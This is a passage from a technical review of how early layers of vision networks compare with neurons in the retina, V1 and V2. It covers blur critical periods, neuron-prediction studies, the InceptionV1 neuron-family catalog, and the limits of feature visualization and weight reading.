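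If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error could reach three times the normal level. In a second experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs and began at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, during the period of rapid learning, and later blurring had little or no effect.

The kind of disruption mattered too. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels caused no lasting harm. Replacing every image with random noise did less damage than blurring. Achille and colleagues reason that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine structure does not exist, while noise contains no information about images for it to learn.

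It would be natural to conclude that blurring stops the first layer from forming its edge filters. Achille's team tested where the harm occurs by measuring the Fisher information of each layer's weights,

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\big\|^2$$

where $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. The value is high if small changes to the weights strongly affect the predictions. With sharp images, it was concentrated in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, it had shifted to higher layers and did not return, while the lowest layers remained "virtually untouched".

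The measurement makes lasting damage to the first layer less likely but does not rule it out, because layers with different filters can have the same Fisher information. A theoretical argument also suggests that the first layer alone does not explain lasting harm. Chowers and Weiss's one-layer model learns each component of the images independently, so a period of blur would only delay its learning of fine patterns. Lasting harm must come from something the model leaves out. Interaction between layers is a good candidate, since Achille and colleagues found that the damage grew as they added convolutional layers.

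Frankle and colleagues used the same degree of blur and got an apparently opposite result. Forty epochs of training on blurred images with correct labels prepared ResNet-20 for pruning about as well as 500 ordinary updates. But they tested whether a pruned network could still train well, not whether a full network could match one that had never seen blurred images. Forty epochs is also at the lower end of the range where Achille's team found lasting harm.

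"Early" can refer to very different lengths of time. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists studies that put the early phase on CIFAR datasets at 10 to 100 epochs. The changes that Frankle's team found essential for pruning take little more than one epoch.

Achille and colleagues compare the layers to stages of the visual system. In animals deprived of normal vision, most of the damage is in V1, while the retina, the lateral geniculate nucleus and the areas beyond V1 change little. They see a parallel in the network, where blurring affected the middle layers most. The match is loose, however, if one pairs the stages by what their cells detect. Oriented receptive fields first appear in the cat's V1, but in many classifiers they appear in the first layer, one of the layers that blurring left almost unchanged.

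## Comparisons with neurons in the retina, V1 and V2, from 2019

Achille's team compared network layers with visual areas by looking at where poor early vision caused damage in each. A more direct test is to show the same images to a network and to an animal or a person, and measure how well the responses agree using regression, similarity matrices or tuning properties.

### How to compare a layer with recorded neurons

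In regression, researchers fit a weighted sum of a layer's outputs to each neuron's responses, then test the prediction on images they left out of the fit. A neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial, and no model can predict that noise. A common score therefore counts only the explainable variance:

$$\mathrm{FEV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\mathrm{Var} - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

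Here MSE is the mean squared prediction error, Var is the total variance of the responses, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between repeats of the same image. If these are 8, 10 and 6, the model accounts for half of the explainable variance but only a fifth of the total variance.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's units can predict the neuron's response, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron. For example, the sum of two edge units of opposite polarity might predict a complex cell very well, although each unit responds to only one polarity.

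Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting. For each pair of images, researchers calculate how much the two response patterns differ, usually as 1 minus their correlation across units or neurons. They make one matrix of these dissimilarities for the network and one for the brain. The score is the rank correlation between the two matrices. RSA shows whether images that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain, but it cannot match units to neurons, because shuffling the units leaves the matrix unchanged.

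The score can also depend on how researchers normalize the data. Suppose the responses of three recording sites, relative to each site's average activity, are 1, −1, 0 for image A and −1, 1, 0 for image B. The correlation between these patterns is −1, so their dissimilarity is 2. If the sites' average activities are 0, 10 and 20 and researchers don't subtract these averages, the patterns are 1, 9, 20 and −1, 11, 20. These correlate at 0.985, so their dissimilarity is only 0.015.

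Comparing tuning properties addresses the question of neuron families most directly. Researchers measure properties such as how sharply units and neurons are tuned to orientation, or the shape of their receptive fields, as Ringach did for macaque cells and learned filters. A match is evidence of similarity only in the properties they chose to measure.

All three methods need controls. High-contrast images excite almost any visual system strongly, so an untrained network or a simple measure of contrast may also score well.

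### A narrow layer produces center-surround units

*A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain why cells at the output of the retina have round receptive fields while V1 cells have oriented ones. Efficient coding could explain each shape, but only by assuming different constraints for the retina and V1. Lindsey's team proposed that the difference arises because the optic nerve's limited number of fibers restricts what the retina can send.

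They built the network that Harris and colleagues later used to study color. Its second "retinal" layer is the bottleneck, and the layers after it represent the cortex. They trained it on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with 9×9 filters and 32 channels in every convolutional layer except the bottleneck. To map a unit's receptive field, they calculated how a slight change to each pixel of a blank image would change the unit's output. This is mathematically equivalent to a standard method in which physiologists show a cell faint random noise and average the patterns that make it fire.

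The second retinal layer had mostly oriented receptive fields when it had 32 channels, but center-surround ones when it had four or fewer. In the ​narrower networks, oriented fields appeared in the next layer. Lindsey and colleagues then added another narrow layer to represent the lateral geniculate nucleus. Both narrow layers developed center-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the network widened again.

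A likely reason is that a single oriented filter misses edges at right angles to it, while a round filter responds to edges of every orientation. InceptionV1's first layer instead expands 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 outputs. If this explanation is right, oriented filters should appear in that layer, and they do.

A further experiment showed that the formation of center-surround fields depends on the number of cells, not the number of cell types. Lindsey's team let the retinal filters differ from one position to another, so every cell could become its own type. Center-surround fields still formed, in two groups that matched the retina's ON cells (excited by light in the center) and OFF cells (excited by darkness there).

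The connections also fitted Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. Oriented units drew mainly on center-surround units lined up along their preferred edge. Most units in the first cortical layer behaved like simple cells, and most in the second behaved like complex cells. The second-layer units counted as complex because their preferred patterns varied with the random starting image.

The resemblance did not extend to the first retinal layer, which had no clear structure, or to the later cortical layers, where receptive fields were neither clearly oriented nor round. Lindsey and colleagues also compared their units with general descriptions of cells, not with recordings. Their result shows that a bottleneck is enough to produce the two shapes in this order, but not that animals have them because of one.

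The number of cortical layers affected the retinal units too. With more layers above them, the retinal units were more linear, meaning a weighted sum of pixels predicted their outputs better, but their outputs separated the object categories less well. Lindsey's team saw a parallel in mice and primates. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse is thought to detect predators overhead, while the most common one in primates is nearly linear.

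*Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) found a similar pattern in color networks of two to five layers without a bottleneck. A linear classifier predicted the object category from the first layer more accurately in two-layer networks than in deeper ones, while a nonlinear classifier was more accurate in the deeper networks. What an early unit detects therefore depends partly on how much processing follows it.

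### Which layers best predict V1

*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with recordings from individual neurons. Two awake macaques viewed 1,450 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, and textures synthesized from them, for 60 milliseconds each. The team recorded 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the images accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the response.

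They then predicted each neuron's firing rate $r$ from one layer of VGG-19, a 16-convolution network that had already learned to classify ImageNet:

$$r(x) = \exp\left(w^\top \Phi(x) + b\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the neuron. The best layer required 25,601 fitted numbers per neuron, so the team penalized weights that were not sparse and smooth. Without the penalties, the score fell from 52% to 33%.

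| Model | Explainable variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| One linear filter followed by a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network trained on the recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filters with simple-cell and complex-cell outputs | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer (conv3_1) | 51.6% |

In VGG-19 the scores rose up to the fifth layer and then declined. Receptive field size partly explains this. First-layer filters are only 3 pixels wide, less than 0.1 degrees of visual angle at the scale Cadena's team used. Fifth-layer units cover 24 pixels, or 0.68 degrees, about the size expected for the recorded neurons. When the team rescaled the images, the best layer shifted toward one with receptive fields of a suitable size. The fourth layer came close with smaller images, but no combination of layer and scale beat the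 fifth layer at the original scale.

InceptionV1's conv2d2 layer has the nearest maximum width, at 19 pixels. If size were all that mattered and the images had the same scale, V1 would correspond to InceptionV1's third layer or the narrowest branch of its fourth. InceptionV1's first layer is not necessarily the best model of V1, even though its Gabor-like filters look like simple cells.

VGG-19's lead over the hand-built Gabor filters is only six percentage points. To find its source, Cadena and colleagues ran Gabor patterns through their fitted models of the neurons and measured tuning curves. The lead did not depend on how sharply a neuron was tuned to orientation, or on whether it was closer to a simple or a complex cell. They suspect that the Gabor model lacks something general, such as divisive normalization, in which other cells' activity scales down a cell's response. Even the best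 model left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained.

The network trained on the recordings predicted V1 responses nearly as well as VGG-19 without learning to recognize objects, though it needed more recordings. Training on object labels is therefore not the only way to obtain features that predict V1. The fit matched each neuron to a combination of units rather than a single one. On average, 20 of the 256 channels in VGG-19's fifth layer accounted for 82% of the sum of squared fitted weights.

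### Natural textures and V2

In 2013, Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found stimuli that distinguish V2 from V1. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes how researchers make them. A program analyzes a photograph of a texture with simulated simple and complex cells, then adjusts random noise until its statistics match the photograph's. The result still looks like noise if the program matches only the power spectrum, but often resembles the original texture if it also matches how the outputs of the simulated cells vary together.

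*Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the finding that V2 neurons respond more strongly to the textures than to the noise, but V1 neurons do not. The energy model suggests an explanation for the V1 result. The average squared output of a linear filter over an image depends only on the image's power spectrum, which the texture and the noise share. A complex cell that follows the model therefore has the same average response to both.

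Researchers measure the preference with a modulation index,

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

which is 0.2 for a neuron that fires 12 times for the texture and 8 times for the noise. Ziemba and colleagues found that most V2 neurons had only a modest preference when the patches were small, and that it grew with patch size. The mechanism probably draws on an area larger than the receptive field that small stimuli reveal.

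Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, showed the same kinds of images to a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used 15 types of texture, with 15 samples of each and matching noise. Second-layer units had a higher modulation index than first-layer units, and their responses to samples of the same texture were more similar. However, the network needed more than 103 units to separate the textures as well as 103 recorded V2 neurons did.

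Laskar and colleagues compared the network with the recordings in more detail using the set of units that best fitted the V2 data. The match first appeared in the second layer, after the ReLU, and max pooling improved it. AlexNet's form of normalization made little difference. Later layers matched V2 slightly better. Selecting the best units favors the network, since a large pool is likely to contain some with the right properties. However, random weights gave a worse match, so training must account for part of the match.

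This match is easier to obtain because the textures differ from the noise in how the outputs of V1-like filters vary together, which a second layer is well placed to detect. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* reports that model V2 cells acquire the preference for textures just by taking weighted sums of V1 inputs. AlexNet's result is therefore good evidence for a second stage of processing but weaker evidence that its particular second-layer units resemble V2 cells. Unlike AlexNet, the brain also has feedback. V2 neurons prefer textures from the start of their response, while in V1 a difference appears only later, perhaps because of feedback from V2.

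### Fixed V1-like front ends

Other researchers build V1-like filters into a network to see whether they improve its performance. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which puts a fixed model of V1 in front of a trainable classifier. The model has Gabor filters based on physiological measurements, simple-cell and complex-cell outputs, and random noise similar to that of neurons. Adding this model made the classifiers more robust to altered images. Noise alone can also increase robustness, so the filters may not explain all of the improvement.

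In January 2026, *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* tested fixed filters without noise. The networks had to recognize ten objects on a turntable in grayscale images. Each network trained on images from one camera distance and was tested on three others. The table gives the average accuracy over the four training distances, with five runs for each.

| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases, same scale | Two phases, different scales |
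|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.06% | 88.24% | 91.08% | 94.39% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.37% | 86.43% | 87.57% | 88.85% |
| AlexNet | 61.92% | 66.04% | 66.33% | 68.59% |

Every set of filters helped AlexNet, which has the fewest layers of the three. ResNet18 benefited only when the filters covered two scales, and filters with a single phase and scale made it worse. These filters can therefore replace some learning when data are scarce, but a poor selection discards useful information. The study tested whether the filters are useful but did not compare the networks with brain data, so it does not show whether they resemble V1.

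Pandey and colleagues instead used fixed filters that were random but had realistic structure. They modelled the receptive fields of V1 cells in mice and monkeys as random draws from a Gaussian distribution with a covariance matrix $C$. This keeps the irregularities that a fitted Gabor function smooths away. If $C = \Phi\Lambda^2\Phi^\top$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are patterns and $\Lambda$ gives their strengths, the output of a filter $w$ for image $x$ is

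$$w^\top x = z^\top\left(\Lambda\Phi^\top x\right)$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers. The filter strengthens some patterns in the image, weakens others, and then mixes them at random. On synthetic tasks, networks that trained only their output weights needed fewer examples and fewer units with these filters than with unstructured random ones.

### Do untrained networks match V1 better?

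In April 2026, Nils Leutenegger reported that a network with ordinary random weights matched human V1 better than trained versions of the same network. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* used fMRI recordings of three people viewing 720 photographs of objects. fMRI measures blood oxygen changes in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The networks had three convolutional layers. Leutenegger trained them on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either backpropagation, the standard method, or one of three methods meant to be closer to biology.

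The untrained network had an RSA score of 0.053 at V1, compared with 0.022 for backpropagation and 0.009 to 0.027 for the other methods. All the scores are low, but so was the agreement between people. One person's similarity matrix correlated at only 0.051 with the average of the other two.

In the filter analysis, the first-layer filters of these CIFAR-10 networks were barely more Gabor-like than random filters for all four training methods. The experiment therefore could not test whether Gabor-like filters match V1.

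The untrained network's lead also depended on image size. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found no difference when the networks received the photographs at 32 pixels, the size used in training. The lead grew steadily with image size, reaching 0.030 at 224 pixels. Each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network.

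In November, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced most of the lead to how the fMRI data had been normalized. The responses to the 720 photographs came from one scanning session per person, but the original analysis had normalized each voxel over all sessions. This left the session's average pattern in the data, like the unsubtracted activity in the earlier example. A second source, the Natural Scenes Dataset, has 515 images that eight people each saw three times over many sessions. The table shows the untrained network's RSA score minus that of the network trained with backpropagation.

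| Dataset | No normalization | Over all sessions | Within each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 3 people | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset, 8 people | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

Before downloading the unnormalized Natural Scenes data, Leutenegger predicted that the lead would appear there, and it did in all eight people. With the average pattern left in, the dissimilarity between two images depends mostly on how strongly each one activates that pattern. In V1, this activation rises with the image's contrast. The untrained network's matrix depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did. Removing the effect of response strength from both the brain and network matrices changed the lead from 0.116 to −0.009.

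Regression avoids the problem because adding a constant to a voxel's responses changes only the intercept of the fit. With regression, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets. In one version of the analysis on the Natural Scenes data, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one, but a model that used only brightness and local contrast reached 0.417.

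Part of the untrained network's original lead remains unexplained. The network still led by 0.023 in the original data when measured with Euclidean distance, which a shared pattern does not affect, but it did not lead in the Natural Scenes data. In a note added to the April paper, Leutenegger states that its central result is not robust.

The corrected results remove an argument against convergence, the idea that brains and trained networks arrive at similar early features, but they add little support for it. If brightness and contrast predict V1 voxels better than a trained network does, then a network's success at predicting fMRI responses is not evidence that it shares edge detectors with the brain. Cadena's recordings are stronger evidence because they come from individual neurons, and the network predicted them slightly better than a bank of Gabor filters did. But the regression combined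 many channels to predict each neuron, so it doesn't show that any single channel matches a neuron. To show that a particular neuron family exists in the brain, researchers would need to find cells with the same tuning, as they have tried to do with the "bipartite" cells of mouse V1.

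## The 2020 catalog of InceptionV1's first five layers

In 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues published a catalog of neuron families in the journal Distill, covering all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. Anyone looking for these families in a brain or another network needs such a list to start from. The catalog grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. The early layers were the easiest place to begin because they have few units and each unit is only a few steps from the pixels.

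### How the team sorted the units

*Feature Visualization — Appendix*, from 2017, had already shown a visualization of every unit from mixed3a onward, and it describes the images for mixed3a and mixed3b simply as textures. The 2020 catalog divides the units in those two layers into many families, including curves, small circles, fur and object boundaries. For the catalog, the team used visualizations along with photographs that excited a unit, the earlier units that feed into it and the later units that use its output.

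They then grouped units that seemed alike and named each group. They had no formula for how alike two units had to be. They planned entire articles about some units but spent only a few minutes on many others. For readers who suspected cherry-picking, they put online each unit's 50 strongest connections to the previous layer and 50 strongest to the next.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" presents its neuron families as provisional. It suggests that some are "real", but calls many others "categories of convenience" and expresses little confidence in some. The main aim was to help researchers navigate the network. The paper compares this work to the periodic table and the classification of species, which people drew up before they had a theory to justify them. The comparison gives a reason to try sorting units, but it isn't evidence that these particular groups will last.

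In a conference talk from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision, which would be around 845 of 1,056. The team had spent only a few minutes on many units, so "quite well" probably often meant that they had found a label easily and seen nothing to contradict it.

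### The families, layer by layer

The table lists the main families. Where a percentage appears, it is the family's share of its layer.

| Layer | Family | What its units detect |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters (44%) | Edges or stripes of one orientation, width and polarity |
| | Color contrast (about 41%) | One color beside a roughly complementary one |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabor | An oriented edge, whatever its exact position or polarity |
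| | Gabor-like | Edges, with less selectivity for a single orientation |
| | Low frequency | Coarse patterns |
| | Color contrast, color, multicolor | Color patterns, with more tolerance for variation than in conv2d0 |
| | Hatch | Hatched patterns |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about 25%) | A single, longer line |
| | Tiny curves, corners, divergence | The first pieces of shapes |
| | Color contrast, color center-surround | A color border, or a spot in a different color from its surroundings |
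| | Textures | Hatched, striped, coarse or fine texture |
| mixed3a | Curves | A curve of one orientation |
| | High-low frequency (6%) | Fine texture on one side, smooth or coarse pattern on the other |
| | Black and white | The absence of color |
| | Small circles and eyes | A small round shape |
| | Triangles and other angles | Lines that meet at an angle |
| | Brightness gradients | A change from dark to light |
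| | Fur precursors | Simple fur-like texture |
| mixed3b | Boundaries | The border of an object, from several cues |
| | Curve-based shapes | Circles, spirals, S-shapes and similar forms |
| | Oriented fur | Fur that parts in a certain direction |
| | Early heads | Crude, very small heads |
| | Color center-surround | A colored spot, sometimes larger than in conv2d2 |

The shares for conv2d0 come from two sources. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) counts 28 Gabor filters out of 64. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalog, puts the two families together at 85% of the layer, which leaves about ten units uncategorized. The 6% in mixed3a comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which reports fifteen of these neurons among the layer's 256 units.

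The borders between families are not sharp. In conv2d2, where the first lines and tiny curves appear, units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. For instance, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that runs along its preferred line. Some families are also very small. The catalog lists only one detector for very tiny circles in conv2d2.

The catalog mostly names units after the pattern that excites them, so a family's name can also reveal little about what the units do for the network. Later layers often seem to use the triangle detectors in mixed3a just to detect several edges at once, or together with many other units to detect convex boundaries. Someone who sorted units by their use in the next layer might have grouped these with the edge detectors.

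The last layer, mixed3b, was the hardest to sort. It contains boundary and head detectors, which hardly seem "early", as well as simple color units much like those in conv2d2. Many of its units stayed uncategorized because no short description fit them. Some seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

Other units respond to several clear but unrelated features, and Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic. Their example, from the deeper layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualizations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no feature common to all three. A catalog that assigns each unit to one family has no good place for such a unit, which is one reason researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for other elements to classify.

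### Why the first layer is messy

The first layer of every vision model that Olah's team had examined consisted mostly of Gabor filters and color-contrast units. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, but its filters are less clean than those of other models, and the team called them "messy".

They said they could not know the cause, but thought it likely that the error signal had not reached the early layers well during training. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, before batch normalization and the Adam algorithm, which both make deep networks easier to train, were in general use. Batch normalization rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and spread, which helps keep the error signal from fading as it travels back through the layers. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that receives a weak signal can still change by a normal amount.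 For comparison, they cited a later version of InceptionV1 in the TF-Slim library, which adds batch normalization and has crisper filters.

Szegedy's team had the same worry when they added two temporary classifiers. The comparison with the later version supports the guess, but batch normalization affects training in other ways besides changing the strength of the signal in the first layer. A better test would measure that signal in networks trained with and without batch normalization, and check whether the filters get cleaner as the signal gets stronger. If the guess is right, some of the uncategorized units in conv2d0 may be unfinished Gabor or color filters rather than another kind of detector.

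### Comparison with automatic methods

Researchers can also label units without looking at each one. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a set of images with labels for colors, textures, objects and other concepts. It marks the regions where a unit is most active and scores their overlap with each concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the area where the unit is active and $C$ is the area labeled with the concept, both measured over all the images. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. This method is much faster than sorting by hand and depends less on one person's judgment.

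Olah's team compared Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b with their own. They found many units that looked like curve, divot, boundary or eye detectors in photographs, but that Network Dissection had matched weakly with something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, it matched unit 372 best with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left.

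The method makes this mistake because it always picks the best label on its list, even when the right one is missing. Whiskers usually lie inside or close to the outline of a cat, so the unit's active area overlaps with "cat" more than with unrelated concepts. Olah's team could invent the label "whiskers", but that label depends on what the researcher happens to notice.

Dey and colleagues tried an automatic method that needs no list of labels. For each of one million ImageNet photographs, they recorded the activity of all the units in a layer at one random position. They then used independent component analysis to find 16 directions in this activity. For each direction, they generated a row of images from one extreme to the other and looked for the property that changed along the row.

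Dey's team had worked out from the catalog's families seven properties that should appear in conv2d0 and conv2d1: the frequency, angle and phase of the Gabor filters, and four color pairs such as orange against blue. Independent component analysis found all seven in both layers. Principal component analysis missed two in conv2d0 and one in conv2d1. As a control, the team ran the methods on an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters whose properties they had set. Independent component analysis again found every property, while principal component analysis missed the angle.

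This is modest support for the catalog. People still had to judge what changed along each row, and they knew what they hoped to find, which Dey and colleagues note could lead to confirmation bias. They also made no predictions for the low-frequency, multicolor and hatch families. Because a property such as angle varies smoothly from unit to unit, finding it shows that the units differ in the expected ways, but not that there are gaps between families.

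### How well visualizations predict a unit's behavior

The catalog shows a feature visualization for each unit as a memorable name, not a full description. If a visualization is misleading, readers will misunderstand the unit.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much synthetic visualizations and photographs help people predict a unit's response. They used the same trained InceptionV1 as the catalog. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that drove its activity as low as possible. These images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, excited the unit.

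Ten people with experience of such networks did this for 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualizations and 92% with photographs (guessing would give 50%), and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 other units, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret gave slightly but not significantly better results than random ones, so the attractive examples in publications are probably not a special case.

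The second experiment also included trials with one strongly exciting image, which is closer to what a reader sees when browsing the catalog. Accuracy fell to about 65% with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. A reader can therefore learn rather little about a unit from one picture, even when the choice is between two extremes. Photographs that excite a unit to similar degrees would be harder to tell apart.

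Borowski and colleagues tested units from mixed3a to the last Inception layer, a range that includes only two of the catalog's five layers. Their results may not apply to the first three, which respond to simpler patterns.

Their test also measures prediction, not knowledge of what causes a response. Someone who mistook curve unit 379 for a clock detector could do well, because the correct answer would often be another clock. Photographs can leave the cause unclear in deeper layers too. In his talk, Olah showed a mixed4b unit whose top photographs contained dog heads. The unit could have been detecting only a snout, or a kind of fur found on heads. Its visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favored the dog-head interpretation. Better scores for photographs are thus a reason to use them alongside visualizations, as the catalog did, rather than instead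 of them.

### How visualizations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can have nothing to do with what a unit does on photographs. They built a unit for the end of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when someone visualizes it. The trick needs a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With $F$ as the original feather unit, $D$ as the donut unit and $k$ as a large constant, the new unit computes

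$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and the second equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, and only $D$ remains. Visualization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so it optimizes only the donut unit. Geirhos's team did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, ResNet-50, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

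Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 in the catalog, so these tricks prove only that visualizations can fail to match a network's normal behavior. Geirhos's team therefore also tested the unmodified network. They generated visualizations for its output categories and compared the activity these caused in each layer with the activity from photographs of the same category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as the activity from photographs of different categories.

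Those layers include all five in the catalog, but the result is little evidence about the catalog's own pictures, because the visualizations tested were of final categories, not of curve or color units. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features, and the early layers respond to low-level features such as edges and colors. A test relevant to the catalog would check whether a visualization of, say, a mixed3b unit activates the same units in conv2d2 and mixed3a as photographs that excite that unit.

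Their theoretical argument does apply to every layer. Feature visualization looks for the image that excites a unit most, and sometimes also for the one that excites it least. Two different units can share both. Suppose that the values of two pixels lie between 0 and 1, and that two units compute

$$f = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are fully bright, and their minimum of 0 when both are dark. But if only the first pixel is bright, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. The inputs that produce the extremes show the sign of each weight, but not how much each pixel contributes to the total.

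Suppose we know only the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Guessing the midpoint for any other image then gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural network units in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error or a correct prediction of whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

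However, a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a trained unit may be far from it. Borowski's participants achieved 82%, which shows that visualizations of real units usually carry some information about photographs. Geirhos's team advises using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with other methods. They add that photographs are not a perfect check either, because a network's maker can manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

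### What weights and tuning curves add

Reading the weights resolves the two-pixel example, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 clearly differ from weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A first-layer unit is also a weighted sum over pixels, so conv2d0 hardly needs visualizations. Weights would also show what the feather unit computes, because tracing its inputs would lead to a donut unit and a photograph classifier.

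In later layers, interpreting the weights depends on labels for the earlier units. Those labels may come from visualizations, so one wrong label in conv2d2 could lead researchers to misinterpret several units in mixed3a. The first layer's filters act directly on pixels and need no labels, so researchers can check the labels from there upward. The team's hand-set curve detectors are one such check. Olah explained in his talk that a small Python program had filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The close match with the trained units would be unlikely if many labels along the way were wrong. This supports the labels for families that lead up to curves, but not for those that don't, such as fur.

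Tuning curves show a unit's responses between its extremes. Curve units respond strongly to drawn curves near their preferred orientation but not to straight lines or sharp corners. A visualization of a unit's maximum response cannot show how weakly the unit responds to those lines and corners. *Curve Detectors* reports that the family covers every orientation.

Even so, Olah and colleagues do not rule out that something else occasionally excites these units. They found no sign of a second cause in the large weights, but they did not understand the role of many small weights. They conclude that any other cause must be rare or weak. That conclusion rests on months of work on one family, and there is no comparable evidence for the labels of units they studied for only a few minutes each.

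## How each layer's units are built from the weights of the layer before, 2020–2021

A curve detector in mixed3b is five layers above the pixels. Olah's team studied those layers one at a time to find out how the network combines short pieces of edge into lines, curves and circles.

### Reading the weights between hidden layers

A unit in a later layer has one grid of weights for each of its input units, and each grid is easy to draw as a picture. A mixed3b unit can have 256 such grids, so the team started with the grids whose weights were largest overall.

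For the many units in mixed3a and mixed3b that sit behind a narrow 1×1 convolution, or bottleneck, the team multiplied the two sets of weights together. The products are called expanded weights:

$$V_{ij}(p) = \sum_k A_{ik}\,B_{kj}(p)$$

Here $A_{ik}$ is the weight from input unit $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $B_{kj}(p)$ is the weight from that channel to output unit $j$ at position $p$.

Suppose an input unit has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to two bottleneck channels, which have weights of 2 and 1 to the output unit. The expanded weight is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so an input of 10 should add 8 to the output unit's sum. If other inputs hold both channels at 4, the sum does rise by 8, because the first channel rises by 5 and the second falls by 2 (5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 8). But if both channels start at 0, the ReLU keeps the second from falling, and the sum rises by 10 instead. Expanded weights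 are therefore exact only while every bottleneck channel stays above zero.

The same multiplication can span whole layers. *Visualizing Weights* recommends computing it as a gradient through a copy of the network in which linear operations replace the nonlinear ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that this is not a great approximation of the network's behavior but gives a reasonable idea of how an earlier unit would influence a later one. The approximation fails badly for boundary unit 345 in mixed3b, where excitation and inhibition from the same texture unit two layers back cancel out. In such cases, researchers can compute the gradient for a particular image or look for the largest gradient that any image can produce.

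### Complex Gabor units

The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 can respond to either polarity because Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs, with each filter's weights the negative of its partner's. Responding across different positions also requires shifted copies of these filters.

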